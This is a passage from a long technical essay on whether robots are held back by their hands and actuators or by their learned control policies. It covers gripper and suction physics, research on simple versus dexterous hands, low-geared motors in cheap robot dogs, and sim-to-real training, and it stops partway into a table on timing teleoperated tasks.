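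Hausman's explanation of why handling is hard suggests that some skill should transfer between robots anyway. He says walking mostly requires modelling your own body, whereas the difficulty in handling comes from how the world reacts. Cloth folds and cups tip over no matter which robot touches them, so a policy that has seen this with one machine has learned something useful for another. But an object's reaction also depends on how soft and wide the finger is. Much of the knowledge of where to reach and what to do next should therefore transfer to a new hand, but less of the skill in fine contact. This is consistent with the DexWild result, in which policies got worse when the ratio of human to robot data was too high.

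Transfer between tasks also has limits. Springenberg said that learning to press coffee better did not make the robot better at folding boxes, although the same training recipe worked for both. Software teams can prepare for a future hand, but they will probably have to collect a lot of data with it once it exists.

### What would change a believer's mind

Levine expects better software to push hardware to its limit eventually. If policies matched skilled operators on the same robot and the robot still couldn't do the work people wanted, the remaining problem would be the machine. Hausman says this point is still some way off, because robots with simple hardware do not yet perform at the level of a human operator. Tests of the operators could provide evidence sooner. If practised people with good controls, seeing only through the robot's cameras, failed at a large share of ordinary jobs,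 the remote-control argument would instead suggest that hardware is the limit.

Someone could also repeat the π*0.6 experiment with the training method and data budget fixed and the hand changed. If a stronger or more sensitive hand raised success rates by more than spending the same money on data, it would be hard to argue that intelligence is the bottleneck. Neither Levine nor Hausman cites such a comparison.

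Breakdowns could make the plan fail even if today's hands are strong and precise enough. Both men are counting on what Levine calls a flywheel, in which robots do useful work, collect data as they work, and improve enough to take on more. Hausman says the cost of this data is "basically negative", since the robot earns money while it learns. That is true only if the robot earns more than its repairs and supervision cost. In May 2026 Levine was still describing the company's box-folding and coffee stations as experiments, so there was little commercial evidence either way. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger, quotes Brooks's rule that robots need more than ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time at low cost. Hausman had expected a first commercial deployment to take about five years, and says it took the company less than two.

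## The case for simple grippers over humanlike hands

Levine leaves open how many fingers a robot needs. Most of the people who equip factories and warehouses have settled on two, or on a suction cup. They don't think a gripper can match a human hand, but they argue that most of the handling companies will pay for is picking up a fairly predictable range of things and putting them somewhere else, which an end effector with one motor, or only a pump, already does. Where it fails, an employer can often change the tool, the packaging or the order of the work for less than the price of a hand with twenty motors. If they are right, a shortage of good hands matters less than Brooks thinks, and robots can be profitable before anyone produces the general policies that Levine and Hausman are working on.

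### How a suction cup and a gripper hold things

A suction cup relies on the pressure of the air around it. A pump removes some of the air under the cup, and the higher pressure outside presses cup and object together. The force is the pressure difference multiplied by the area that the cup covers:

*F* = Δ*p* × *A*

Suppose a suction cup is 40 mm across and the pump keeps the pressure under it 60 kilopascals (kPa) below room pressure. Its area is about 0.00126 m², so the force is 60,000 × 0.00126, or about 75 N, enough to hold 7.7 kg motionless. If the arm accelerates upwards at 5 m/s², the object pulls down with about 50% more force, and a safety factor of two brings the load down to about 2.5 kg. A better pump helps only a little, since the pressure difference can't exceed atmospheric pressure, about 100 kPa. Using a bigger cup or several cups side by side helps more.

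The cup also has to sit near the object's centre of mass. If the centre of mass lies a distance *d* to one side, the object tilts and peels away the nearer edge of the cup. The largest weight a rigid cup of radius *r* can hold then falls to *F* × *r*/(*r* + *d*), so the 40 mm cup can hold only a quarter as much weight when it grips 60 mm off centre.

Leaks cause most of the other failures. Air passes through knitted cloth, a net of oranges or a wire-mesh pencil holder. The lip of the cup can't seal against a surface that is deeply ridged, dusty or more tightly curved than the cup, and a thin plastic bag wrinkles under it. A high-airflow blower, like a vacuum cleaner's, can keep up with small leaks, though at a lower pressure difference. But suction needs only one exposed face, so it can lift a carton out of a tightly packed row where neither jaws nor human fingers would fit.

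A parallel-jaw gripper relies on friction. If each jaw presses with a force *N*, and the coefficient of friction between pad and object is μ, each pad can support up to μ*N*. The two together support

*F* = 2μ*N*

With rubber pads (μ = 0.5) and the same acceleration and safety factor as before, the two pads together must supply about 30 N of friction to hold a 1 kg bottle. Each jaw must therefore squeeze with about 30 N, which is near the bottom of the Robotiq gripper's range of 20 to 235 N. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.1, the squeeze has to rise to about 150 N, which the gripper can supply but which may crush a thin plastic bottle. A raspberry is harder still. It weighs about 4 g, and a squeeze of 0.04 N would hold it, but the gripper's minimum is 500 times that.

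A gripper can also fail because of an object's shape. Jaws slip off a tapering object if its sides slope by more than the angle whose tangent is μ, about 27 degrees for these pads. Small pads also resist twisting poorly. A squeeze of about 6 N keeps a 0.6 kg hammer from falling, but if the jaws hold the handle 15 cm from the centre of mass, the head swings down unless round pads 20 mm across squeeze with roughly 130 N. A person prevents this by wrapping their fingers around the handle and bracing it against the palm.

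A gripper's jaws have nothing to squeeze when a coin lies flat on a table. According to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025), people often solve the same problem by sliding a flat object to the table's edge. A robot with a gripper can do that too, without extra hardware.

### Fewer motors, harder planning

The usual argument for complicated hands starts with tasks that require turning an object within the grip. The roboticist Kenneth Salisbury worked out how many joints this takes if the fingertips touch the object at points that neither roll nor slide. The hand needs at least three fingers to hold the object securely. Each fingertip has to follow its contact point in three dimensions as the object turns, which takes three joints per finger, or nine in all. Salisbury therefore designed a hand with nine joints, and later research hands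 had from 9 to 32 actuators.

Antonio Bicchi, an engineer at the University of Pisa, questioned the assumptions behind this count in *Hands for Dexterous Manipulation and Robust Grasping* (2000). In most jobs the object only has to end up in the right position, and its path there doesn't matter. A gripper can therefore put it down and pick it up again from another side. This takes extra time, and some irregular objects rest stably in only a few poses. Fingers can also let the object slide a little in a controlled way, as human fingers do almost constantly.

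Bicchi emphasized rolling most. A ball rolled between two flat plates around a closed loop can return to its starting point facing a different way. Parking a car relies on a similar effect, since a car can't move directly sideways but can get there through a sequence of forward and backward moves. Two motors are enough to bring a ball on a plane to any position and orientation. Bicchi and his colleague Marigo showed that three are enough, in theory, for any convex object. The Pisa group then built a gripper with four motors and two flat jaws, each with a turning disc. It could move a convex object to any pose by rolling it between the jaws, and could work out an unfamiliar object's shape by touch while doing so.

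Using fewer motors makes planning and control harder. Bicchi admitted that designing a simple device for a difficult job takes much more work than designing a complicated one, and that no one yet had a feedback rule to steady the pose of a rolling object, even a ball. He also conceded in a footnote that the human hand is probably minimalistic too if the range of tasks is wide enough.

Ten years later, *Generality and Simple Hands* (Mason, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2010) returned to the trade-off, this time starting from simple hands. Matthew Mason and his co-authors, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, accepted that complex hands can do more kinds of things, because fingers grip by matching an object's shape and each extra joint lets them take more shapes. But they pointed out that people do a wide range of work with prosthetic hooks, remote-controlled pincers and a hardware-store pickup tool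 with four springy steel fingers driven by one plunger. With a person controlling it, a simple hand could do far more than any autonomous robot of the time had done with any hand.

Their own prototype copied the pickup tool, with three fingers and a sensor measuring the angle of each. It closed on whatever was in a bin without positioning its fingers carefully. Because an object settles into only a few stable positions between the fingers, a program trained on earlier grasps could use the finger angles to estimate what the hand was holding and how the object was positioned.

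Later work has borne out Mason's main claim. Physical Intelligence's household robots had plain two-fingered grippers, and better policies gave them skills that earlier autonomous systems lacked. The evidence for Bicchi's proposal is more mixed. Reinforcement learning now produces feedback controllers for turning objects in a hand without anyone deriving a rule on paper. But the best-known demonstrations, including OpenAI's in 2019 and Sanctuary AI's, used hands with about twenty joints, so they show that learning can solve the control problem but not whether three or four motors would be enough outside a laboratory.

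### What companies have chosen

From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a public contest in which robots had to take listed products off a shelf or out of a bin. None of the three winning teams used a humanlike hand. The 2015 winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, used suction supplied by a vacuum cleaner. The 2016 winner, from Delft, and the 2017 winner, from Australia, both combined suction with a two-fingered gripper.

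Amazon's own robots also use suction. Its Sparrow arm picks individual products with a cluster of suction cups, and its Robin arm lifts parcels with suction. Vulcan, a newer robot with force sensing, uses suction to take items out of storage. The logistics company DHL unloads trailers with Stretch, a robot whose arm ends in a panel of suction cups. Boston Dynamics makes both Stretch and the humanoid Atlas.

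Much of the success of simple grippers depends on packaging. A cardboard carton has flat, fairly airtight faces and a centre of mass near the middle. A shipper that owns both the goods and the robots can make items easier to grip by putting a colander in a box or a loose bundle in a stiff sealed bag. Bicchi likewise thought simple grippers suited workplaces where the designer has some control over the environment. He expected short product runs to make them less practical, because companies would not want to design a new gripper every few months.

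Teams have chosen simple hands even for settings they did not control. The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a US military contest in which robots opened doors, turned valves and cut through a wall with a power drill. Fabisch and colleagues report that 15 of the 25 teams used hands with three or four fingers and fewer motors than joints. Springs or linkages in such hands let the fingers wrap around an object without separate control of each joint. None of the other ten used a humanlike hand with a motor for every joint. At Cybathlon, a Swiss contest in assistive technology, the winner of a race for users of powered arm prostheses wore a hook operated by body movement.

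Price explains some of these choices. In early 2026, Kinisi, a British robotics company, had ten of its KR1 robots on commercial trial, using strong pincers for heavy boxes and suction for delicate goods. Capital Business' *Get a grip* (2026) reports that the company's own three-fingered hand cost about £4,000 to make, while the pincer it uses now costs £400. Prototypes usually cost more to make than mass-produced parts, so the gap should shrink with volume. But Kinisi's head, Bren Pierce, also worries about durability and mass production. He would still prefer a single hand for everything, and says that "everyone has been dreaming for 40 years" of one.

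The commercial record is biased evidence for simple grippers, because companies buy robots for the jobs that robots can do. A survey of working robots will always find that their end effectors are good enough, and it will miss the jobs that people still do because grippers failed at them. The essay *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* makes a similar point about videos of robots with two-fingered grippers, because companies don't publish demonstrations of what their robots can't do. To support the claim that most paid handling needs only a gripper, someone would have to check the jobs people now do one by one.

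### How many joints are worth having

Pei reports that engineers at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, analysed 1,827 standard operating procedures from factories and compared hands with different numbers of degrees of freedom (DoF). Hands with 17 to 21 DoF achieved stable grasps 15 to 38% more often, on average, than hands with 6 to 15. Beyond 23 DoF the gains became small. The engineers also looked for joints that nearly always move together, since one motor can drive both. The last joint of a finger, for example, bends about a third as far as the one before it.

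Xiaomi was studying its own market, and its hand has 21 DoF, at the top of the best-performing range. The comparison also starts at six DoF, so it leaves out the one-motor gripper and the suction cup. A stable grasp is only the first step in most procedures, and the later steps may need more joints or fewer. A factory owner would want to know how many of the 1,827 procedures a £400 pincer could complete, which an average over all of them can't show. Still, the study counts against the strongest version of the simple-gripper case, because the procedures came from real factories and the extra joints helped.

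Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and compared the features of each hand with the skills its builders had demonstrated. They found no benefit from humanlike form for moving an object within the hand. Hands with simpler mechanisms did it as well. However, hands with more complicated mechanisms performed a wider variety of tasks.

Both results come from what researchers chose to publish. A group that has paid for a hand with twenty joints will probably try more kinds of task with it, so ambition, rather than the joints, may explain some of the link between a hand's complexity and the variety of its tasks. The finding on human form is harder to explain this way, since people who build humanlike hands usually want to show off exactly this skill.

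Studies of people also support simpler hands. Most types of human grasp apply force with only three fingers and use the others for fine adjustments. When people turn a round object within their grip, two or three fingers give a larger range of movement than four or five. For people with prostheses, Fabisch and colleagues cite evidence that a flexible wrist matters more than dexterous fingers. But they also cite people born with six working fingers on a hand, who can tie a shoelace with that hand alone. This suggests that extra fingers can help, but it is not a reason to stop at five.

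In *DexMachina*, Mandi, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison of whole hands. They started with recordings of a person using both hands on objects with moving parts, such as picking up a waffle iron and opening and closing its lid in mid-air, and trained pairs of simulated robot hands to reproduce the objects' motion. At first a virtual controller moved the object along the recorded path while the policy learned where to put the fingers. As the policy improved, the controller weakened until the hands had to move the object unaided. The same training method ran on six models of hand, so differences in the results mostly reflected the hands.

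The larger hands with a motor for every joint learned faster and reached higher success rates. The Allegro hand, which has four long fingers and looks less human than the others, was among the best. Of the three hands close to human size, the Schunk hand, with powered fingertips and a folding palm, beat the Inspire and Ability hands, which have fewer motors. The researchers concluded that degrees of freedom matter more than similarity in size. The hands with fewer motors often compensated with a different strategy. To close a notebook, a pair of more capable hands used one hand to hold it up and the other to close the cover, while the Inspire pair used both hands to steady and close it.

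The experiment was run only in simulation. The policies received exact object positions, the researchers had to estimate physical properties of the hands, such as their mass and inertia, and the simulated motors couldn't overheat or break. The researchers also warn that the large hands would do badly with small things such as tweezers. Still, the experiment agrees with the other two that more independently moving joints help when an object has to move a lot, while a close copy of the human hand adds little. This finding doesn't fully support either side of the argument. A design that follows from it has two pairs of fingers facing each other. Fabisch and colleagues describe such hands, made by Yale researchers and the company Tesollo, which can hold an object with some fingers while the others shift their grip.

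### Why the fingers come back

Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, one of Mason's co-authors in 2010, has worked on Atlas as its hands have gained fingers. The hydraulic Atlas of early 2023 had a claw with one fixed finger and one that moved. The electric Atlas had three digits and then, in 2026, four. In 2025 Popular Science quoted Rodriguez as saying that the company had stopped at three because unnecessary fingers reduced reliability, raised costs and slowed development. He also said that the work was pushing his team "naturally and organically, into more anthropomorphic designs".

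Much of that pressure comes from tools. Factories already own drills and screwdrivers made for people, and a robot that can hold them saves its owner from buying a second set. In 2000, Bicchi made the same exception for handles, consoles and tools. Honda advertises its sixteen-jointed hand as able to use tools designed for humans. Boston Dynamics says it wants Atlas to fit a heavy visible part to a car without scratching it, then pick up the screws or tools to fasten it. A robot could swap end effectors between those steps, but if the work alternates every few seconds, swapping takes up much of the shift.

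A company can avoid the problem by bolting the screwdriver to the robot's wrist, and factories often do. This suits a robot that drives screws all day, but it is much less attractive for one that shares a workbench with people. Still, using human tools doesn't necessarily require a full human hand. To use a drill, a robot needs one part of its hand to hold the grip and another to pull the trigger. The teams in the DARPA contest managed this with three or four fingers, and Boston Dynamics demonstrated it with a four-digit hand controlled by a person.

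*Robot Hands Are Getting Better* also lists door handles, long thin objects and turning things within the hand as jobs that grippers can't do. The hammer calculation supports this for long objects. The essay overstates the problem with turning, because Bicchi's four-motor gripper could reorient convex objects and Physical Intelligence's robot reoriented a key. But a single-motor gripper still needs wrist turns or a second arm to turn an object, as it does with a shirt button, and a cramped space may leave no room for them.

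People leave gaps in machines, cupboards and clothes that fit a human hand, which is another reason to copy human proportions. But a slimmer gripper might be narrow enough to enter the shirt sleeve that Physical Intelligence's gripper couldn't. Many dexterous hands are even bulkier because of their motors. The Allegro hand did well with waffle irons in simulation partly because its fingers are so long, but long fingers are a nuisance inside a sleeve.

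The newest argument for humanlike hands is that a hand with human joints and proportions can learn more directly from recordings of people. Its builders may then need less robot data, even if another shape could do the job as well. For training, Pei therefore narrows the question of whether robots need humanlike hands to how closely the joints and cameras must match a person's for human data to transfer. Grippers can also learn from people, who can record demonstrations while holding a copy of the robot's gripper in each hand.

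Pei expects the market to stay split between hands of 6 to 12 DoF for high-volume industrial grasping and hands of 20 to 22 DoF for research, data collection and general-purpose humanoids. This forecast supports pincers less than it seems to, because even the lower-DoF hands have several fingers. One six-DoF hand costs about US$930 according to Pei and roughly US$1,500 according to *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, while Kinisi's pincer costs about US$540. With a price difference that small, a buyer might reasonably choose the multi-fingered hand if it lasts as long as the pincer.

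## The case that hardware makes learning possible: low-geared motors and cheap four-legged robots

Supporters of the fourth position agree with Levine that robots mainly lack good policies, but they blame much of the shortage on machines that are hard to learn on. Engineers can't train a policy in simulation if they can't predict how a joint will respond to a command, and they can't refine it on the real robot if the policy's first mistake strips a gear. On this view, a robot has to be predictable, hard to break, and cheap enough for many people to experiment on to get learning started, but it doesn't have to be especially strong or precise.

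The main example is walking. In the mid-2010s only a few laboratories and companies had legged robots that could run, and engineers wrote the controllers by hand. Today a robot dog costs about US$4,000, and reinforcement learning in simulation is a standard way to teach one to walk. Engineers redesigned the motors in the same years, and supporters of this position think the new motors were a major reason for the change.

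### What gears do to a joint

A motor's torque is proportional to its current *I*, so it can be written as *kI*. Gears with ratio *N* multiply it, and if they waste nothing, the joint gets

τ = *N* × *kI*

The current also heats the motor's windings at a rate of *I*²*R*, where *R* is their resistance. Replacing *I* with the current needed for a given joint torque gives

heat = *R*τ² / (*N*²*k*²)

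so the heat falls with the square of the gear ratio. Inertia moves the other way. When the joint accelerates at a rate α, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor, with inertia *J*) has to accelerate *N* times as fast. This takes a motor torque of *JN*α, which counts *N* times over at the joint. The joint therefore behaves as if it carried an extra inertia of

*J*ref = *N*² × *J*

*A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (Katz, 2018) describes a motor with a rotor inertia of 0.000072 kg·m², fitted with 6:1 gears for a small four-legged robot. The right-hand column below shows what the same motor would do with 100:1 gears, ignoring friction.

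| | 6:1 gears | 100:1 gears |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque needed for 6.9 N·m at the joint | 1.15 N·m | 0.069 N·m |
| Heat in the windings, relative to 100:1 | 278 | 1 |
| Reflected inertia | 0.0026 kg·m² | 0.72 kg·m² |
| The same inertia as a weight at the end of a 20 cm link | 65 g | 18 kg |
| Top joint speed | 40 rad/s | 2.4 rad/s |

With 100:1 gears the motor would barely warm up, but the leg would swing as if it had an 18 kg weight on the end, nearly twice the target weight of Katz's whole robot, about 9.5 kg. If the foot hit a stone, the joint would hardly give, so the gears and body would absorb the impact.

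Katz also calculated how hard a collision loads the smallest gear. The peak torque on it is the joint's speed multiplied by the gear ratio, the rotor inertia and the natural frequency at which the leg springs back. The gear can withstand 11 N·m. At 6:1 and full speed, it survives if the frequency stays below about 101 Hz, which Katz expected ordinary links and a soft foot to ensure. At 100:1, it would survive a collision at the same speed only if the leg were soft enough to lower the frequency to about 6 Hz. A running robot's foot may touch the ground for only 80 milliseconds, which is too short for a leg that soft to control its push.

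The older solution, called a series elastic actuator, was to keep the high gear ratio and put a spring between the gears and the leg. The spring protects the gears, and its stretch shows how much force the joint is producing, but the spring also slows the joint's response. Wensing, Wang and colleagues calculated in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* that a leg like their robot's could respond at about 80 Hz without a spring and 13.5 Hz with one.

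They recommended low gearing instead, with a wide motor to limit the heat. Torque grows with the square of the rotor's radius, so doubling the diameter of a thin, ring-shaped motor and halving its length keeps its mass about the same and doubles its torque, or produces the same torque with a quarter of the heat. A wide enough motor would need no gears, but the MIT Cheetah would have needed motors 76 cm across and 5 mm long. The engineers had room for 12.5 cm and chose a 5.8:1 gear ratio, the largest they could get from a single set of standard gears.

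A wide motor brings less benefit than the *N*² rule suggests. Doubling the diameter at the same mass quadruples the rotor's inertia, so halving the gear ratio only brings the reflected inertia back to its original value. Wensing and colleagues show this in their equations and attribute the wide motor's advantage to effects the ideal equations ignore. A low ratio needs fewer gears, which reduces friction and weight, and the motor's current then gives a better estimate of the force at the foot.

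The larger gain comes from legs pushing hard for a moment and then resting, which lets a designer run the motor far beyond the torque it could sustain. Katz's actuator produces 17 N·m at its peak but only 6.9 N·m continuously. To sustain 17 N·m, the same motor would need gearing of about 15:1, which would make its reflected inertia six times as high. A finger holding a bottle has to keep applying force without rest, and it has no room for a wide motor.

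### From a custom motor to a robot dog for US$4,000

The MIT Cheetah had custom motors with roughly three times the torque per kilogram of the off-the-shelf model in its predecessor. The robot could bound with its feet on the ground for as little as 85 milliseconds at a time, pushing with more than 450 N. But every part of its actuators was custom, and the laboratory made them in small numbers with little concern for cost. Katz adds that the later Cheetah 3 took several people to operate safely and was strong enough to wreck itself or injure someone, which made its owners reluctant to try anything adventurous.

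He copied the principle with cheap parts. Factories already mass-produced wide, flat motors for large hobby drones, and he bought one for US$60 to US$90. A complete set of stock gears fit inside its hollow centre. He used ordinary bearings at a few dollars each instead of a type that would have raised the parts cost by half. The finished actuator weighed 480 g and cost about US$300 in parts. His whole robot, later known as the Mini Cheetah, cost less to build than one actuator of its larger relative, and it could do a backflip.

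Katz saved money by ignoring qualities that factory robots need. His joints had about 0.3 degrees of play, and he thought foot placement to within a centimetre was good enough. On Cheetah 3, friction and other effects caused torque errors of about 10%, which the controllers didn't need to account for.

In *The Mini Cheetah Robot* (2019), Katz writes that he spent about a year building ten more of the robots, partly to lend to other research groups. According to a later thesis from the same laboratory, *Design of a high torque density modular actuator for dynamic robots*, mismatches between simulated and real physics often damage a robot during testing. The Mini Cheetah used the same actuator at every joint, so a broken one was quick to replace.

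The Chinese company Unitree took cheap quadrupeds into mass production. It launched its first, the Laikago, in 2017, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026). Katz had not yet finished his thesis, so Unitree's robots are not simply a commercial version of his. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022, at an average price of 38,600 yuan, and 17,946 in the first nine months of 2025. From 2023 to 2025 it sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

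In 2026 a reporter paid $4,017 for a Unitree robot dog, according to Understanding AI's *I spent $4,000 on a robot dog from China*. Boston Dynamics' Spot, which is larger and more capable, went on sale in 2020 for $74,500. Unitree's average price was already below $6,000 in 2022, so most of the gap came from building a simpler machine in volume, not from later price cuts. Unitree's new models are not always cheaper, and a collectible robot dog it launched in November 2026 costs 43,900 yuan ($6,150), according to Global Times' *Unitree's first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026). Unitree's experience with quadrupeds also helped it make cheap humanoids. Its R1 now starts at 29,900 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026).

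### How robots learned to walk

The people who built the MIT robots mostly wrote their controllers from equations. Katz's backflip came from a program that planned the jump on a two-dimensional model of the robot. Reinforcement learning for walking developed separately, on different machines. Kohl and Stone used a simple form of it in 2004, in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They let three of Sony's Aibo toy dogs adjust a dozen numbers describing their gait, and after about three hours of walking back and forth, the dogs were faster than with gaits tuned by hand. The Aibos were cheap and tough, and their motors were highly geared.

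A neural network needs so much practice to learn to walk that it in effect has to train in simulation. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used Minitaur, a small robot whose motors drive its legs without gears. Policies that walked well in the simulator failed on the robot. The team then modeled the motors more accurately, simulated the delay between reading a sensor and moving a leg, and randomly varied properties such as mass and friction during training. After these changes, the policies trotted and galloped on the real robot.

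In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot built at ETH Zurich. ANYmal was hard to simulate because each joint had a motor, a high-ratio gear and a spring, and the combination was hard to describe accurately with equations. The researchers recorded a few minutes of commands and the resulting torques, and trained a small neural network to predict the torques from the commands. The simulator used this network for the joints and ordinary physics for the movement of the body. With policies trained this way, ANYmal ran 25% faster than before and could get up after a fall. Policies trained with an idealised motor model failed on the real robot.

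Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) then took on rough ground in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. They first trained a "teacher" policy with information available only in simulation, such as the shape of the ground and its friction. They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher's actions using only the recent history of the robot's own joint and body sensors, so it had to infer the ground from how its legs moved. ANYmal walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water without cameras, though it had encountered none of these in simulation.

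These methods still took hours or days of computing. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. A policy for flat ground took under four minutes to train, and one for uneven ground took about twenty. The team transferred the result to a real ANYmal. Researchers could now change the reward or the robot and see the effect within minutes.

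By 2026 the most striking demonstrations came from robots with two legs. Understanding AI (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, while the fastest a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. The article gives no details of how the builders controlled the sprinter, and a sprint robot's speed may come as much from special motors and light legs as from its policy. Unitree's humanoids also did spins and backflips at a televised gala in February 2026 without anyone steering them.

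Endurance is less impressive. The reporter with the $4,017 robot dog walked it two miles downhill to work with charge to spare, but on the uphill walk home in 30 °C heat its steps grew laboured. Its internal temperature reached 84 °C, its battery fell to 5%, and it collapsed within sight of his front door. He couldn't tell whether heat or the low battery caused the collapse. Climbing requires steady torque, and motors with low gear ratios are poorly suited to providing it.

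### How much the motors explain

Low-geared motors were not strictly necessary for robots to learn. ANYmal, which learned to cross mud and rubble in 2020, had high gear ratios and springs. Low gearing wasn't sufficient either, since Minitaur had no gears and its first policies still failed until the team improved the simulation. Both teams solved the problem by finding out how their real actuators behaved. A joint with little friction is easier to describe in equations, but a few minutes of recordings were enough to model ANYmal's joints.

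Low gearing made a clearer difference to what the robots could do after learning. ANYmal's actuators turned at no more than 12 rad/s, compared with 40 rad/s for Katz's. They could vary a small torque about 70 times a second, but a torque of 10 N·m only 24 times. Katz judged that robots with actuators like ANYmal's could not run at high speed. In 2022, Margolis, Yang and colleagues reported in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* that the Mini Cheetah had reached 3.9 m/s with a learned policy, more than twice ANYmal's 1.5 m/s in 2019. No policy can exceed a joint's top speed, but the motors can't explain the whole gain because the software was also three years newer.

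Low prices also mattered, because they let more people test walking policies on real robots and take risks with them. Levine wants cheap robots for a different reason, so that many of them can collect data. Walking policies got nearly all their practice in simulation, so even Rudin's team needed only one real robot. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then tried it on sand, mud and hiking trails with a Unitree A1. Unitree's dogs are now common in university laboratories, which can afford to replace a part after a fall.

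Fast simulation is the strongest candidate for what had been missing. But it was a software advance that ran on hardware made for other purposes, so the learning-first camp can also cite this history. Levine could point out that ANYmal's motors were good enough in 2019 and that the robot learned to walk as soon as somebody trained it properly. A supporter of the enabling-hardware view can fairly reply that reinforcement learning can only use what the body allows, and that researchers learn nothing from a robot that breaks at its first fall. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate the causes, in which the same research groups work on fragile, expensive legs with the same training budget.

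### Whether hands can repeat it

Part of this approach has already been applied to hands. Tendon-driven hands are hard to simulate for much the same reason as ANYmal. Pei describes a project that trained a network to predict tendon forces to within 3% of the maximum motor force. This cut the mismatch between simulation and reality by 41% and improved fingertip tracking on the real fingers by 50%. So a hand may not need a motor in every joint to learn in simulation, although most of the mismatch remained.

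Cheap hands for learning also exist. The LEAP Hand, released in 2023, costs about US$2,000 in parts and takes four hours to assemble. It outperformed the Allegro, a standard research hand, at roughly an eighth of the price. The Aero Hand Open costs US$314 and comes with a simulation model.

Toughness is further behind. The Awiwi hand, which withstood a hammer blow, relies on springs that also move its fingers more than five times as fast as the motors alone could, a design closer to ANYmal's than to the Mini Cheetah's. The newer ORCA hand has joints that dislocate before they break, and it ran 10,000 cycles in a row without failing. That is a good result for a laboratory hand, but at one grasp every ten seconds it amounts to about 28 hours of practice. Learning by trial and error on a real hand is possible at that scale. For example, a system called AutoDex tries grasps, checks them and resets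 the objects with no one present, and it collected 3,593 grasps at 4.8 times the speed of teleoperation. A policy that needs millions of attempts still has to get them in simulation.

The larger difference, which Hausman pointed to, is that objects react when a hand touches them. Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Simulators handle a few feet touching firm ground much better than many small contacts with something that bends or slides. Walking also tolerated a centimetre of error in where the foot landed, but a hand that far off would miss a buttonhole. In January 2026 Holson published a second list of household tasks, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no one who had announced a solution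 to any of them.

Even so, the body affects what a hand can learn. Pei cites ISyHand, a hand with a palm that can bend. After reinforcement learning, it was significantly better at turning a cube than a version with a fixed palm. In another test, a gripper with a joint of adjustable stiffness was 60% more successful than a rigid one at putting a peg into a hole. Both tests are small, and neither measures what spending the same money on more training would have achieved.

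### Human recordings and the shape of the hand

Robot hands could learn from recordings of human hands, a source of practice that robot dogs never needed. If simulation can't supply enough realistic contact, these recordings might, and a hand's shape could then matter to learning in a way that gear ratios never did.

EgoScale, one large test of this in Pei's survey, trained on 20,854 hours of first-person video with hand movements labelled. The error on held-out data fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of hours, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by about the same amount. Task completion on the robot rose from 30% to 71% as the human data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The project also added about 50 hours of human recordings matched to the robot's set-up and 4 hours from the robot itself, and average success was 54% higher than without the human pretraining. The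 result carried over to a three-fingered hand, so a robot hand doesn't have to closely copy the human hand to benefit from human data.

Liber-0, a company project, found that the quality of recordings matters more than their quantity. In its tests, 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing sensor gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. Glove data plus a quarter of the usual robot demonstrations scored 75.6 for task progress, slightly above the 72.8 from the full set of robot demonstrations alone. Going from one glove wearer to a hundred, with the number of recordings held constant, raised the score of a policy trained only on glove data from 12.7 to 40.1.

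Supporters of humanlike robots can also cite Liber-0's finding that, given the same glove data, its robot scored 28.3 points higher on average than a conventional arm. But the humanlike features Pei lists are a wrist with three degrees of freedom and cameras on the chest and wrists, positioned to match the human recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finger shape. All of these results come from the company's own blog, without public code, and need independent confirmation before anyone designs a hand around them.

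Pei still regards robot data as the anchor for human recordings, although one company, Sunday, reports training a model called ACT-1 without any robot data. DexWild's collectors recorded 9,290 demonstrations in 93 places. With two parts human data to one part robot data, DexWild reached 68.5% success in unfamiliar surroundings, about four times the rate with robot data alone. UniDex had almost no success without robot data, and estimated that two human demonstrations were worth about one robot demonstration.

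Some teams avoid the mismatch by having people wear the robot's own hand while they work. RealDexUMI did this with an 11-joint hand that has a camera and fingertip touch sensors, and reported 88.75% success over eight tasks. Because the recordings match that hand exactly, they fit other hands less well. The maker of a robot dog can change the legs and retrain in simulation within the hour, but a company with thousands of hours of recordings matched to one hand has a reason to keep that hand, even after it knows how to build a better one.

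## What people achieve when they operate robots remotely

Hausman points out that robots could clean a house more than a decade ago with a person at the controls, but he doesn't say how long it took. The time matters because an operator who takes ten minutes to clear a table shows that the robot can do the job, but only slowly. To see how much of the slowdown comes from the machine and how much from the policy, researchers need to time the same task done with bare hands, by remote operation, and by the robot alone.

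### Timing one task three ways

A slow method that always works can beat a fast one that often fails, so the comparison has to cover speed and reliability together. Successes per hour does this. If an attempt takes *t* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*, then

successes per hour = 3,600 × *p* / *t*

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Seconds per attempt | Success rate | Successes per hour |
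|---|---|---|---|
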